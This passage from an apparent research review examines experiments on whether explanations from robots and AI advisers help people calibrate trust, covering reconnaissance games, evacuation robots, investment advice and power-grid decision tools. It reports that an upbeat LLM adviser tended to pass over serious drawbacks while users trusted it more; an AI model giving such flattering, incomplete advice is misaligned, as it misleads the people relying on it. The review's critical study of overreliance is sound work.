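For the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference to any measured outcome. People who saw its confidence made correct decisions 87.8% of the time, compared with 93.4% for people who saw only the verdict. That gap could be due to chance, but the invented example gives a reason to expect somewhat worse decisions, because a robot that expresses doubt about correct verdicts will lead people to take precautions they don't need.

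Gurney and colleagues found another reason to be careful with the scores. The robot's readings and advice followed a script, so people who worked with the same version got the same help. Yet those who made more correct choices rated its benevolence and integrity higher, even after accounting for the type of robot and how often they had followed it. People whose share of correct choices was ten percentage points higher rated its benevolence about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale. There was no clear effect on ratings of ability, but only 78 people had answered all the ability questions, compared with 199 for the others.

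Gurney and colleagues conclude that people give the robot credit for outcomes that depended on their own choices. It is also possible, given the data, that attentive people both play better and view robots more favorably. Either way, if an explanation helps people win, some of the resulting trust may come from winning rather than from the explanation itself.

### More trust and less reliance

*Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) used a similar game with 61 students at a US military school. Every student experienced both conditions, which avoids the problem of comparing groups recruited at different times. Each student completed eight missions of 15 buildings, with a supposedly new robot each time. The robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission, and it stated its confidence in half of the missions.

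| | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Verdicts followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Felt they understood how it decided (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correctly named the faulty part | 41% | 28% |

Trust rose by two points while reliance fell by ten percentage points. The same calculation as before suggests that, with stated confidence, participants followed about 35% of the wrong verdicts, down from practically all of them, and 90% of the right ones, up from about 87%.

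Wang and colleagues think the students distrusted the robot that gave only verdicts because following it had turned out badly. They also note that students followed the more informative robot 78.9% of the time, close to its accuracy of 80%, and take this as a sign of calibration. The match is weak evidence, because someone who ignored one verdict in five at random would also follow 80% of them but would be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The rise in correct decisions to 85.1%, above the 80% they would have reached by following every verdict, shows that the students were choosing well.

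The bottom two rows pose a problem for the argument that understanding justifies trust. Students felt they understood the robot better when it stated its confidence as a percentage, but they were worse at identifying what was wrong with it. A percentage doesn't show how the robot reached its verdict. Wang and colleagues suggest that students who had the percentage relied on it and stopped thinking about the cause, while the others had to work out the fault from experience. The percentage led to better decisions in the game, but someone who has to send the robot for repair needs to know what is wrong with it.

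The robot's promises and appearance had much less effect. In some missions, it admitted each mistake and promised to update its software. This changed none of the measures significantly, though trust in the verdict-only robot was slightly higher with the promise (3.13 against 2.86). The students never saw whether the robot kept its promise. Making the robot look like a dog lowered trust in the first mission, from 4.39 to 3.58, but made no significant difference in later missions, whereas the effect of stated confidence on trust lasted through all of them.

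### A robot that reports what it has learned

Another of the group's experiments, which Gurney and colleagues summarise, used a robot that learned during a single mission of 45 buildings. The robot learned its policy through reinforcement learning, so the researchers had it represent that policy as a decision tree. The path through the tree supplied the reason for each verdict. After a mistake, the robot could also report any change to the tree, or that it would give the same advice if it got the same readings again.

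People who received both kinds of message followed the robot more often and made more correct decisions than people who received only the reasons or no explanation. Those who received only the reasons didn't clearly benefit, which again suggests that reasons are useful when they help people predict the next verdict. The extra reliance came mostly from people following the riskier advice, to go in without gear. Correct decisions also increased, so the added risk seems to have been worthwhile, at least in a game.

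### Following a robot that has already failed

All of these players could simply put on the gear instead of trusting the robot. In an emergency, people may not look for an alternative. Researchers at Georgia Tech, led by Paul Robinette, tested this in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). Each of 26 participants first followed a guide robot through a building when there was no emergency, and for half of them the robot guided badly. Minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and the robot offered to show the way out.

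All 26 people followed the robot, although it hadn't explained its earlier failure or given any reason to think it would do better this time. Only 13 people were in the group that had seen it fail, so the result is still compatible with up to a fifth of people refusing. But it suggests that a robot's bad record may do little to reduce people's reliance on it in an emergency.

This is a useful baseline because it leaves almost no room for explanations to increase reliance. The explanation most worth testing would be one that makes people hesitate, such as a statement that the robot has no information about where the exit is.

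Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested explanations in a simulated building where animated characters moved in a different direction from the one the robot indicated. Explanations made people more likely to follow the robot and leave the crowd. This would save lives if the robot were steering them away from a blocked exit, but people could die if its directions were wrong.

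### Understanding a robot without having to rely on it

The nine-condition user study in *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people understood safe and vulnerable agents under attack, not whether their trust was calibrated. The paper explains an agent's policy with a diagram of the situations it gets into and the actions it takes in each, with estimates of each action's reward and risk of breaking a safety rule. Diagrams of the whole policy worked better than explanations of single actions, but people understood the diagrams about equally well with and without the added safety information.

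Participants in further studies had to choose the safer of two agents. This tests whether people can tell a better agent from a worse one, but not whether someone supervising a single agent would stop its dangerous actions and allow the safe ones. The risk estimates had errors of up to about a third, so they would sometimes mislead even a supervisor who understood the diagram perfectly.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), 39 people watched two simulated robots move around a grid and then predicted their routes in new grids. One group only made predictions, another also explained its reasoning, and a third corrected wrong routes and explained the errors. These wrong routes are the "erroneous examples" in the title. They were chosen because earlier learners had often expected the robot to take them, so the study isn't about robots that fail.

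The experiment supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly by the next day while the other group got worse, and Narayan concludes that writing explanations helps people remember the policy. But the differences weren't statistically significant, and five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group didn't return for the second test, compared with two of the 14 who only made predictions. The experiment was small and tested understanding. It didn't ask anyone to accept or override a robot's decision.

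### When stated confidence is wrong

Of everything the robots reported, their confidence helped people most in rejecting bad verdicts, although the difference between it and the three-sensor message wasn't statistically significant. Confidence also reveals the least about a robot's reasons. Among the bases for trust that Lee and See describe, it counts as information about performance, but on a single verdict rather than in general. The supervisor of the 99% accurate agent lacked this case-by-case information.

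A robot's reported confidence helps only if it falls when the robot is wrong. In the reconnaissance game it did, because the faulty camera conflicted with working sensors. But if a camera and a microphone both failed in heavy rain, they might give matching readings, and the robot would report high confidence while being wrong. Cancro and colleagues recommend that a system also report how far the current situation differs from those in its training, and argue that high confidence is worthless when the difference is large. They warn that researchers use "confidence" for several quantities, including an agent's past success rate, which may explain why some experiments find that reporting confidence helps and others don't.

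Every sentence in the reconnaissance games came from a template, and the decision model filled in the numbers. A language model that rewrites the message could leave out the number, or replace "63% confident" with "fairly sure". To measure the harm from rewriting, researchers could have the same faulty robot send template messages to some people and rewritten ones to others, then count how many of its wrong verdicts each group follows.

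### Danger outside the laboratory

A player who dies in the reconnaissance game loses time and starts again. People who could really be hurt may take more care, as the photocopier experiments suggest they do when more is at stake, or they may take less, because fear and smoke leave little attention for an explanation. The unanimous result at Georgia Tech suggests they take less care, but the smoke there was artificial too. An ethical experiment can't lead people towards a real fire to test whether an explanation stops them. Video clips are even less realistic, since the robot can't hurt the people rating it.

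In real use, misplaced trust in an autonomous system can be fatal. Cancro and colleagues cite the Patriot missile system, whose operators trusted its course of action and shot down a Royal Air Force jet. The operators couldn't repeat that decision with a different level of trust.

The games also make it unusually easy to learn when to doubt the robot. Players saw an error about once every five or six buildings and found out immediately. Suppose the substation robot sends its operator 20 messages a day and one in a thousand is wrong. The operator would get a wrong message about once every 50 days, might never find out it was wrong, and would have little chance to learn to treat 63% as a warning.

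The players could read the message before they went through the door, but a driver whose car has just misread a junction may have only a second or two to take over. An explanation at that point will come too late to help, so a car trained mostly on motorways would do better to warn its driver before it leaves the motorway.

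## Experiments with trading and investment advice

Unlike players of the reconnaissance games, an investor who follows a program's advice doesn't learn at once whether it was right. The investor sees only what the price did next, and a purchase can make or lose money whether or not it was sensible.

Suppose one trading program predicts the direction of the price correctly on 55% of its trades and another on 50%. After 20 trades each, the second program has about a 44% chance of having done at least as well as the first. After 250 trades each, about a year at one trade per trading day, the chance is still about 14%. When people learn this slowly from results which program is better, they have more to gain from a good explanation, but a persuasive explanation of a bad program can also mislead them for longer.

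Noisy outcomes also make it hard for researchers to measure overreliance, because they must first decide which recommendations were wrong. Some judge decisions by what the market did, some plant a bad recommendation, and others ask an expert which investments suit the client. Most of their experiments study investment advice, or a game that stands in for it, rather than trading.

### The same adviser under different labels

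Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, used a game about selling lemonade. Their 449 online players each ran an imaginary stand for 14 days, using coins worth 2 US cents each. Every morning they saw a weather forecast, which was right 80% of the time, and the cost of making a cup, about half a coin. They then chose to make between one and ten cups, which sold for one coin each. Unsold cups were wasted.

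From day 3, after the player had chosen a number, an adviser recommended one, and the player could switch to it. The adviser worked the same way for everybody, and only the line of text around the number differed.

| Label | What the player read |
|---|---|
| Human expert | A human adviser recommends this number |
| No explanation | An algorithm recommends it |
| General | The algorithm uses several years of data from lemonade stands |
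| Inputs | The algorithm uses those data, the player's own sales and market demand |
| Accuracy | The algorithm uses several years of data and is 90% certain |

None of these explanations was faithful, because the researchers had set the adviser to recommend the number of cups that customers would want on every day except day 7. On day 7, every player saw a sunny forecast and the adviser recommended ten cups, but no customers bought any. A player who followed the advice lost about 5 coins, or 10 cents. The 90% figure did match the adviser's record over the game.

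Among players who got no explanation, the share who took the algorithm's advice rose from 58% on day 3 to about 92% on day 7, then fell to 54% the next day, a relative drop of 41%. The drop was only 16% with the inputs label and 21% with the accuracy label. At the end of the game, the adviser started to charge. Players who had seen any of the three explanations offered an average of 1.77 coins (about 3.5 cents) for the algorithm's advice, 76.5% more than the 1.01 coins (about 2 cents) offered by players who had seen none.

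The explanation alone may have increased trust, since the advice was no better with it. A company could therefore add a similar explanation to its product and charge more for the same advice.

The other reading is that explanations stopped people from overreacting. The adviser had been exactly right four days in a row before it failed on day 7, and its recommendation that day was reasonable given the forecast. When the forecast is sunny, making about nine cups is the most profitable choice on average, and making ten adds only about a quarter of a coin in expected waste. The players who stayed with the adviser were therefore right to do so.

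The accuracy label fits this second reading well, since someone who expects one failure in ten has little reason to be shocked by the first. But the inputs label reduced the fall at least as much without mentioning errors, so knowing the error rate can't be the whole explanation. If a sentence about market demand keeps people with a good adviser after a failure, it may well keep them with a bad one too. The experiment couldn't test this because the game had no bad adviser.

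The evidence for the smaller fall is also fairly weak. The p-values are 0.0498 for the inputs label and 0.0445 for the accuracy label, and Ben David and colleagues compared several labels at several points in the game, so one or two such results could easily arise by chance. Part of the difference existed before the failure, because fewer players with the accuracy label were taking the advice on day 7. The published averages imply that about 65% of players with an explanation took the advice on day 8, compared with 54% of those without one. When the researchers controlled for age, gender and questionnaire answers, neither label's difference on day 8 was significant at the 5% level.

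The evidence on payment is stronger, at least for the accuracy label (p = 0.006) and the general label (p = 0.015). Whether the higher offers made sense is harder to judge, because it depends on how many days of advice players thought they were buying. By a rough calculation, even perfect advice earns about 0.8 coins a day more than a player could make by using the forecast well. Players with explanations therefore offered about twice what the advice was worth to a skilful player if they took the price to cover a single day, but too little if they expected several more days of advice.

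Giving players the option to delegate had a larger effect than any label. From day 11, they could let the adviser decide for them without seeing the number. The share who took the advice, either by delegating or by following it themselves, rose from 66% to 94%, only four days after the failure. Explanations made no significant difference here once the researchers applied their controls. Ben David and colleagues suggest that people were glad to hand over the decision, and that the low stakes made this easy.

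### Explaining a loss

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, came closer to real investing. They asked 294 South Koreans with experience of investment funds to imagine receiving three rounds of advice. For two thirds of them, the fund recommended in the second round lost money. Half of that group then read an explanation that mentioned a decline in biotech shares, global interest rates and the risk of concentrating on one sector.

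Han and Ko treat the loss as an error by the adviser, but a fund can lose money even after good advice. The explanation cited both an unexpected change in interest rates, which a client can't blame on the adviser, and the fund's excessive biotech holdings, which the adviser should have noticed beforehand. A client who read the explanation closely might have ended up trusting the adviser less.

Han and Ko report that trust recovered significantly more after an explanation, but final trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.75 out of 7 with the explanation and 4.73 without it. The explanation group must therefore have had lower trust after the loss. Participants gave that rating before they read the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the difference, and the experiment is weak evidence that it repaired trust. Trust also ended above its first-round level in both groups, which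 suggests that participants were growing more comfortable with the adviser, or with the task, even without an explanation.

People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the loss and regained more later. Han and Ko present this as greater sensitivity to performance. But one bad result is poor evidence about a fund adviser, so one might have hoped that financially literate people would react to it less.

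### Predictions about shares, half of them wrong

The experiment closest to trading is in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023), but even there the program only advised, and people did the buying and selling. The 184 participants had little or no experience with shares. Each decided four times whether to buy or sell $100 worth of a company's shares. The money was imaginary, but participants earned a real bonus of 50 pence for every correct decision. Cau and colleagues analysed 734 decisions.

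Participants saw a price chart with technical indicators, such as a measure of how volatile the share was. They also saw a model's prediction of whether the price would be higher in a week, with its confidence as a percentage. The models were correct about 71% of the time in testing, but for the experiment the researchers picked equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and equal numbers with high confidence (75% to 90%) and low confidence (12% to 55%).

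Each participant made one decision without an explanation and one with each of three styles, which Cau and colleagues name after types of reasoning:

- **Inductive:** a table of the three most similar days in the past, from which the reader has to draw a general lesson.
- **Abductive:** the day's indicators, coloured by their SHAP scores. Red cells pushed the prediction towards a rise and blue cells towards a fall, and the reader works out the likeliest story.
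- **Deductive:** a rule with thresholds, of the kind "if volatility is above this value and news sentiment is below that one, the price will fall". The table also showed how much less precise the rule would be without each condition.

These are tables and not narratives, but a narrative could contain the same information.

When the model was confident, participants made the right decision 52.5% of the time with coloured scores and 50.5% with a rule, compared with 43.0% with similar days. Cau and colleagues' regression implies roughly 37% with no explanation. They conclude that coloured scores and rules help people trust a confident model appropriately. The improvement over no explanation is large, but it only raises accuracy to about chance.

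How people acted when the model was confident but wrong matters more. Cau and colleagues report only some of the rates at which people followed the model, but the rest can be calculated from their regression coefficients.

| | Confident and right: followed | Confident and wrong: followed | Unsure and right: followed | Unsure and wrong: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 39% | 63% | 46% | 37% |
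| Similar days | 39% | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| Coloured scores | 46% | 41% | 33% | 52% |
| Rule | 55% | 54% | 39% | 55% |

With coloured scores, people followed far fewer of the confident wrong predictions and slightly more of the confident right ones than they did without an explanation. With a rule, they followed right and wrong predictions equally often. This was still better than having no explanation, when they followed the wrong ones much more often than the right ones.

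When the model was unsure, the same two styles of explanation led people to follow more of its wrong predictions and fewer of its right ones than they did without an explanation. Averaged over both levels of confidence, people made the correct decision between 46% and 47% of the time in all four conditions. Each rate in the table is based on only about 46 decisions and could be off by 14 percentage points either way, so the details are uncertain. But nothing here suggests that explanations helped people overall.

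Cau and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when the model's confidence is high. This advice fits their data, but they derived it from those same data. It would also need testing with a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. The experiment was designed so that predictions with 75% to 90% confidence were wrong half the time, which misled participants who believed the percentages.

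Surprisingly, people without explanations did worse than chance, probably in part because of how the researchers chose the predictions. A confident model's errors usually come in weeks when the market does the opposite of what the indicators suggest. The researchers included as many of those weeks as normal ones, so a sensible reader of the same chart would also have been wrong in many of the test cases. Scoring by the price counts that reader as overreliant, which is the objection Fok and Weld raised with their example of two identical loan applicants.

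In normal use, the bigger problem might be that people reject too much good advice. If a model is right 71% of the time and people respond as they did to the confident predictions, they would make the correct decision about 39% of the time with no explanation, 50% with coloured scores and 52% with a rule. Following every prediction would give 71%. Participants rated the explanation as less helpful to their decisions than either the charts or the prediction.

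### The explanations that European law requires

In Europe, a robo-adviser that recommends a life insurance plan must by law give reasons based on the client's characteristics. People in France use life insurance largely to save and invest, so the plan is in effect a portfolio. In *Quel degré de contrôle*, a talk to French financial supervisors and firms, Bertrand (2023) describes the French version of this duty, article L.522-5 of the insurance code. The seller must state why the contract fits the needs the client has expressed, and must describe the product clearly, accurately and without misleading the client. Bertrand says the rule is meant to help clients understand the advice and calibrate their trust in it, and to make sellers more accountable.

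In *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) tested the first two aims with a simplified robo-adviser called Robex. They avoided market noise by deliberately giving half of the 256 paid participants a recommendation that didn't suit their profile. The other half received one that did. Within each half, each participant saw no explanation, a fixed chart, a chart they could change, or a conversational explanation. The explanations linked the client's answers, such as their goals and existing investments, to the proposed plan. Participants then said whether the plan seemed right for them and answered questions about it, such as how risky it was.

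Explanations didn't improve people's understanding or their ability to accept suitable plans and reject unsuitable ones. People understood the unsuitable plans less well but didn't necessarily reject them. Of the three types of explanation, the conversational ones were closest to a narrative. They increased trust in the recommendations, sometimes to the client's detriment.

A client can confirm the facts in Robex's explanation because she supplied them, but she may not be able to judge whether they justify the plan. The investor who can check only the fifty-day average has a similar problem. According to Bertrand's talk, users said they lacked financial knowledge and didn't feel engaged, while supervisors thought such tools were already too complex even for the people who sell insurance.

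The experiment had only 32 people in each of its eight groups, so explanations may have a modest benefit that it did not detect. Even with the three kinds of explanation pooled, it could have missed a difference of up to about 20 percentage points in how often people rejected unsuitable plans. Participants also had no savings at stake, unlike the customers in a trial on a live French investment platform.

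Written explanations can serve the law's third aim even if the client notices no problem, because they leave a record. A supervisor who reads many of them can find out whether a robo-adviser recommends risky plans to cautious people. Bertrand and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the duty to explain protects clients by informing them, but not that it protects them through supervision.

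### Advisers that people couldn't tell apart

Clients can now ask a language model for financial advice and question it for as long as they like. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had people do this with a small model, Llama-3.1 8B. They measured both trust and the quality of people's decisions, but didn't compare explained advice with unexplained advice.

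Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as someone cautious who wants regular dividends. The adviser asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed four companies with the participant, who ranked them. A financial expert had already ranked the same companies by how well they suited the investor, so a good ranking didn't depend on how the shares later performed. Takayanagi and colleagues scored how closely the two rankings matched, from −1 (the opposite order) to 1 (the same order).

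In one comparison, 29 people used an adviser that took account of the investor's preferences and another that didn't. When the personalised adviser had identified most of the preferences correctly, the average match was 0.48, against 0.11 for the other adviser. When it had got them wrong, the match was −0.23, so people tended to prefer the wrong companies. Participants barely noticed any difference in quality. Even when the personalised adviser had identified their preferences correctly, they rated its knowledge of the shares at 5.86 out of 7, and the other adviser's at 5.81.

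Another 31 people compared advisers with two personalities. The extroverted adviser was warm and upbeat, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. Takayanagi and colleagues noticed that the extroverted adviser tended to pass over serious drawbacks. The average match was lower with the extroverted adviser (0.12) than with the conscientious one (0.26), yet people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.46 against 4.89).

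Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people put more trust in the adviser that gave worse advice. The evidence for both parts of this claim is weak. Each person ranked only four companies, so individual scores vary enough that a gap of 0.14 between averages could easily be chance. The difference in trust was significant on one of two trust questions, and only among people whose preferences both advisers had captured well (apparently 17 people). The comparison of personalised and unpersonalised advice better supports a more modest conclusion, that novices can talk to an adviser at length and still not know how good it is.

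*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) also reports effects of tone and labels. The style of financial advice affected how 285 American adults judged the message and its safety, and calling the source an expert made it seem more knowledgeable. The more people trusted the advice, the more they intended to rely on it. This last finding concerns intentions rather than actual decisions, and people who had already decided to use some advice may have rated it more generously.

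### Good reasons for two opposite portfolios

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied the decisions of 400 South Korean employees who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. Participants divided an imaginary pension among eleven products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system, and could then change their own allocation. The simulated performance of their final portfolio determined their cash bonus.

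People were randomly assigned one of two portfolios, recommended by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from the same table of past returns and risks. GPT-4 Turbo put 30% of the money into one of the riskiest products, while GPT-4o put 5% there and spread the rest more cautiously. Half of each group also read a short paragraph on why the portfolio struck a good balance between growth and stability.

Choi and colleagues scored each portfolio on a scale from 0 (the cautious recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one) rather than as right or wrong, because there is no single right answer to how much risk a person should take. The average scores of the groups given cautious and aggressive advice were 0.37 apart, where a gap of about 0 would mean people had ignored the advice and a gap of 1 would mean everyone had copied it. About four in five people changed their portfolio, and those who did usually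 moved about halfway towards the recommendation. The advice changed how much risk people took, but it didn't detectably improve the return they could expect for that risk.

The gap was 0.41 among people who read a reason and 0.32 among those who saw only the numbers. We would expect this difference if reasons persuade, but it is small enough to be due to chance. Any effect of the written reason was probably small compared with the effect of the numbers.

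Perhaps that is for the best, because each paragraph gave reasonable grounds for its own portfolio, but an employee couldn't use either to choose between the two. The reasons also didn't determine which portfolio the model would recommend. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same request 100 times, its most common portfolio came up only 16 times, so an employee who asked again would probably have received a different one.

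## Studies with grid operators, robot operators and traders

Few people in the investment experiments could judge the advice they received, but professionals are better placed to do so. A grid operator, for example, knows the grid, can compare an explanation with readings from several other instruments, and is held responsible if there is a blackout.

Engineers often assume that people who work with autonomous systems need explanations. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) argues that facility managers, who are legally responsible for a building's safety and comfort, must understand why an AI controller acted, and that an operator who doesn't trust a system will disable it. A project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, says AI use in power grids is limited because planners and operators are reluctant to adopt methods they can't fully understand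 or trust. Neither source provides measurements. The studies that do had few participants: eight grid operators, 21 specialists in underwater robots and, for trading, 12 people who weren't professional traders.

### How an assistant proposes a switching action

If a high-voltage line carries too much power for too long, it disconnects. The power then shifts to other lines and may overload them too. Operators call such overloads congestion. They can relieve it by paying power stations to produce more or less (redispatching), which is expensive. They can also change the paths the power can take by switching, which costs very little. Lines connect at substations to thick conductors called busbars, and switching moves a line from one busbar to another.

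Switching actions are hard to choose because a grid can be configured in so many ways. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) puts the upper limit at 2^532 configurations for a simulated grid with 118 substations, and describes a demonstration assistant that searches them. When the grid becomes unsafe, a neural network picks out promising switching actions, and the program simulates the results of different sequences of them. It also checks whether the grid would survive the loss of one more component, a standard safety rule. The operator sees the proposed actions and makes the final decision.

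An operator can check a proposed action quickly with a single simulation, without knowing why the neural network favoured it, much as one can check a path through Fok and Weld's maze. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) reports that operators already work this way, mostly looking for solutions by hand and validating them in a simulator.

But the simulator depends on a forecast. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, a later paper on the assistant, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) planned switching actions for one set of wind conditions and then changed the wind, for example by raising wind power 25% in the east and cutting it 25% in the west. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a few left the grid much worse off than doing nothing. The explanation "Switched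 because it relieves the overload expected at eight" would be true whether or not the action still worked when the wind changed. An operator could check this by seeing each action's results under several forecasts, and Fuxjäger and colleagues suggest building such a check into the assistant.

Operators can also set how strongly the assistant favors switching over redispatching, so an operator who chose the setting already knows one of the real reasons for its proposals. At the middle setting, its plans needed about a fifth as much redispatching as plans without any switching, and left slightly less congestion.

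### Warnings before a failure

An assistant could also alert operators when they should stop relying on it. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) describe a competition they organised, in which programs ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks. An automated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. A program that had low confidence in its actions could send the operator an alarm naming one of three regions.

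The study used a number, the "attention budget", in place of real operators. The budget held at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the program regained one and a half per day, so it couldn't send alarms constantly. The alarm score counted for 30% of the final result and the cost of running the grid for 70%.

| What happened during the week | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| The grid kept running | 100 |
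| The grid failed, after an alarm 10 to 60 minutes earlier for the right region | Up to 100 |
| The grid failed, after an alarm 10 to 60 minutes earlier for the wrong region | Up to 67 |
| The grid failed without an alarm in that period | −200 |

The best time for an alarm was 35 minutes before the failure, which would give an operator time to study the problem. For an alarm *m* minutes before the failure, the published results fit

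score = 100 × (1 − ((*m* − 35)/25)²) × *F*,

where *F* is 1 for the right region and about 0.67 for a wrong one. (The formula in the paper lacks the square, but the scores match only with it.) An alarm 20 minutes ahead for the wrong region therefore earned 43 points.

The two best programs each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a timely alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Of the seven failures without a timely alarm, six had an alarm only ten minutes ahead, which was too late to count. For the seventh, the last alarm came 75 minutes ahead.

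The alarms were much worse at locating the problem. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine timely alarms named the right region, while guessing would have got about three right. The region is the closest thing to a reason in these alarms, and an operator who believed it would usually have started looking in the wrong place.

Many alarms were also not followed by a failure. The winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the competition, and gave five timely warnings. Some of the other alarms may have been sensible, since an alarm can be justified even if the program then recovers. But each would have interrupted a real operator, who might have started to ignore them.

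Marot and colleagues then found that failures are harder to predict when the program is more capable. They attached a simple alarm rule to a program that did nothing and to one that tried to fix problems. Both programs eventually failed in all 24 test scenarios. The rule gave a successful alarm in 14 scenarios for the idle program and 10 for the active one. When they improved the rule by simulating possible line failures in advance, the number of successful alarms rose to 21 and 13. An overload is a good sign that an idle program is about to fail, but an active program may clear it.

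Warnings should in principle calibrate trust better than reasons, because a warning separates the decisions an operator should doubt from the rest, whereas a fluent reason can accompany any decision. Stated confidence similarly helped players reject wrong verdicts in the reconnaissance games. Developers can also count missed and false alarms before any operator depends on them. But the best program in the competition gave no timely warning of three failures in eight, and an operator who had learned to relax between alarms would have been worse off in those cases. Nobody in the competition tested whether real operators would respond well to the alarms, or compared the alarms with explanations.

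### GridOptions in a Dutch control room

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses an AI-based decision tool called GridOptions. According to Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, it was the first such tool in the control room of a transmission grid operator. Its developers report in *GridOptions Tool* (2024) that its switching strategies are considerably better than those operators already knew. The tool covers only a small part of the grid. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) puts its scope at eight substations and reports that it reduces line congestion by 10% to 20%, even with simple strategies.

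GridOptions presents several strategies with evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both overreliance and underreliance, because an operator given a single recommendation can only accept or reject it. Most of the evidence describes what each strategy would do to the grid. An operator opens a table of the coming hours, finds the overloaded ones, adds the proposed strategies to the table, picks the best, checks how heavily it would load each line, and opens a drawing of the switches to move. None of these steps includes an explanation of why the program chose its strategies.

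Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, and nobody failed one. Four operators needed no help, two asked only about the switch drawings, and two asked for help more often. Trust, measured by questionnaire, averaged 69.2 out of 100. The operators weren't very familiar with AI, were neutral about relying on it, and differed on how much transparency they needed.

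The tool also scored 91.7 out of 100 for usability and zero for workload, but these scores came from only three operators, two of whom the researchers chose because they had done especially well on the tasks. The lead author works for TenneT. More importantly, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the test never included a poor strategy, so it is unclear whether a trust score of 69 is too high, too low or about right. GridOptions is designed to reduce overreliance, but the study has not shown that it does.

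Planting a bad strategy would test that claim, especially if researchers recorded operators' decisions before and after showing them the tool's evidence. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) records decisions this way for drone security.

### What operators do when a forecast is wrong

Koster's (2025) master's thesis at Delft, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, gives a better idea of how operators treat their tools on an ordinary day. He watched eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. His evidence is limited to one observer and a single working day, and one of his supervisors was the lead author of the GridOptions evaluation. However, the thesis describes an incident that could not have occurred in any of the laboratory studies.

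The load on one connection rose to 110% of the safe level, although the forecast had shown no problem. The operator started preparing a backup plan. At 120%, he tried two switching options in the simulator, and neither worked. He then had a section of the grid isolated, which removed the overload but left the grid less able to survive another fault. He also arranged for two producers to cut their output. He looked for the cause only after taking these steps. It was a plant that was producing 70 megawatts after declaring it would produce nothing.

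The operator didn't need a reason during the emergency, because he could see the load and simulate the remedies. Koster writes that operators under pressure sometimes watch only the display of line loads. Afterwards, the operator had to search several systems for the reason, because the forecasts come without explanations. If a faithful explanation of the forecast had included the line "Assumes that this plant produces nothing", he could have compared that with the live reading and found the error quickly.

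Koster reports that operators cross-check in this way because they bear the responsibility, and that they weigh GridOptions' suggestions against their own judgement. But checking takes time, and the grid stays at risk until they finish. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) similarly found that British air traffic controllers keep refining their sense of when to trust their tools as part of their daily work. Both accounts suggest that professionals base much of their trust on experience with the system and independent evidence.

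That habit may not last. In their 2020 paper on assistants, Marot and colleagues worry that persuasive recommendations could lead operators to rely on the system and gradually lose the expertise they need when it fails. An operator who has stopped running simulations by hand will also be worse at noticing a bad explanation.

Some developers instead ask operators for their reasons. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed configurations to operators, asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why, and turned the answers into constraints for the program. These constraints prevent some bad proposals from reaching the control room, which adding a narrative to a bad proposal does not do.

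Larger trials may follow. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, counts 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States whose switching tools are at least partly developed and in operation, but considers the technology to be at an early stage. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on power grids, railways and air traffic, has defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, with procedures for testing operators' trust and workload. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which covers the project's progress to September 2025, gives no results from such tests. The project's grid assistant, AINETUS, is now open source, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, and includes an alarm function, according to AI4REALNET (2026). Researchers could therefore repeat the warning competition with real operators in place of the budget.

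### Short explanations for underwater robots

Operators of underwater robots have less to check an explanation against, because they can't see the vehicle and their connection to it is often poor. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, studied a chat system that answers questions such as why a vehicle is spiralling upwards. The energy industry uses the same kind of remote robot.

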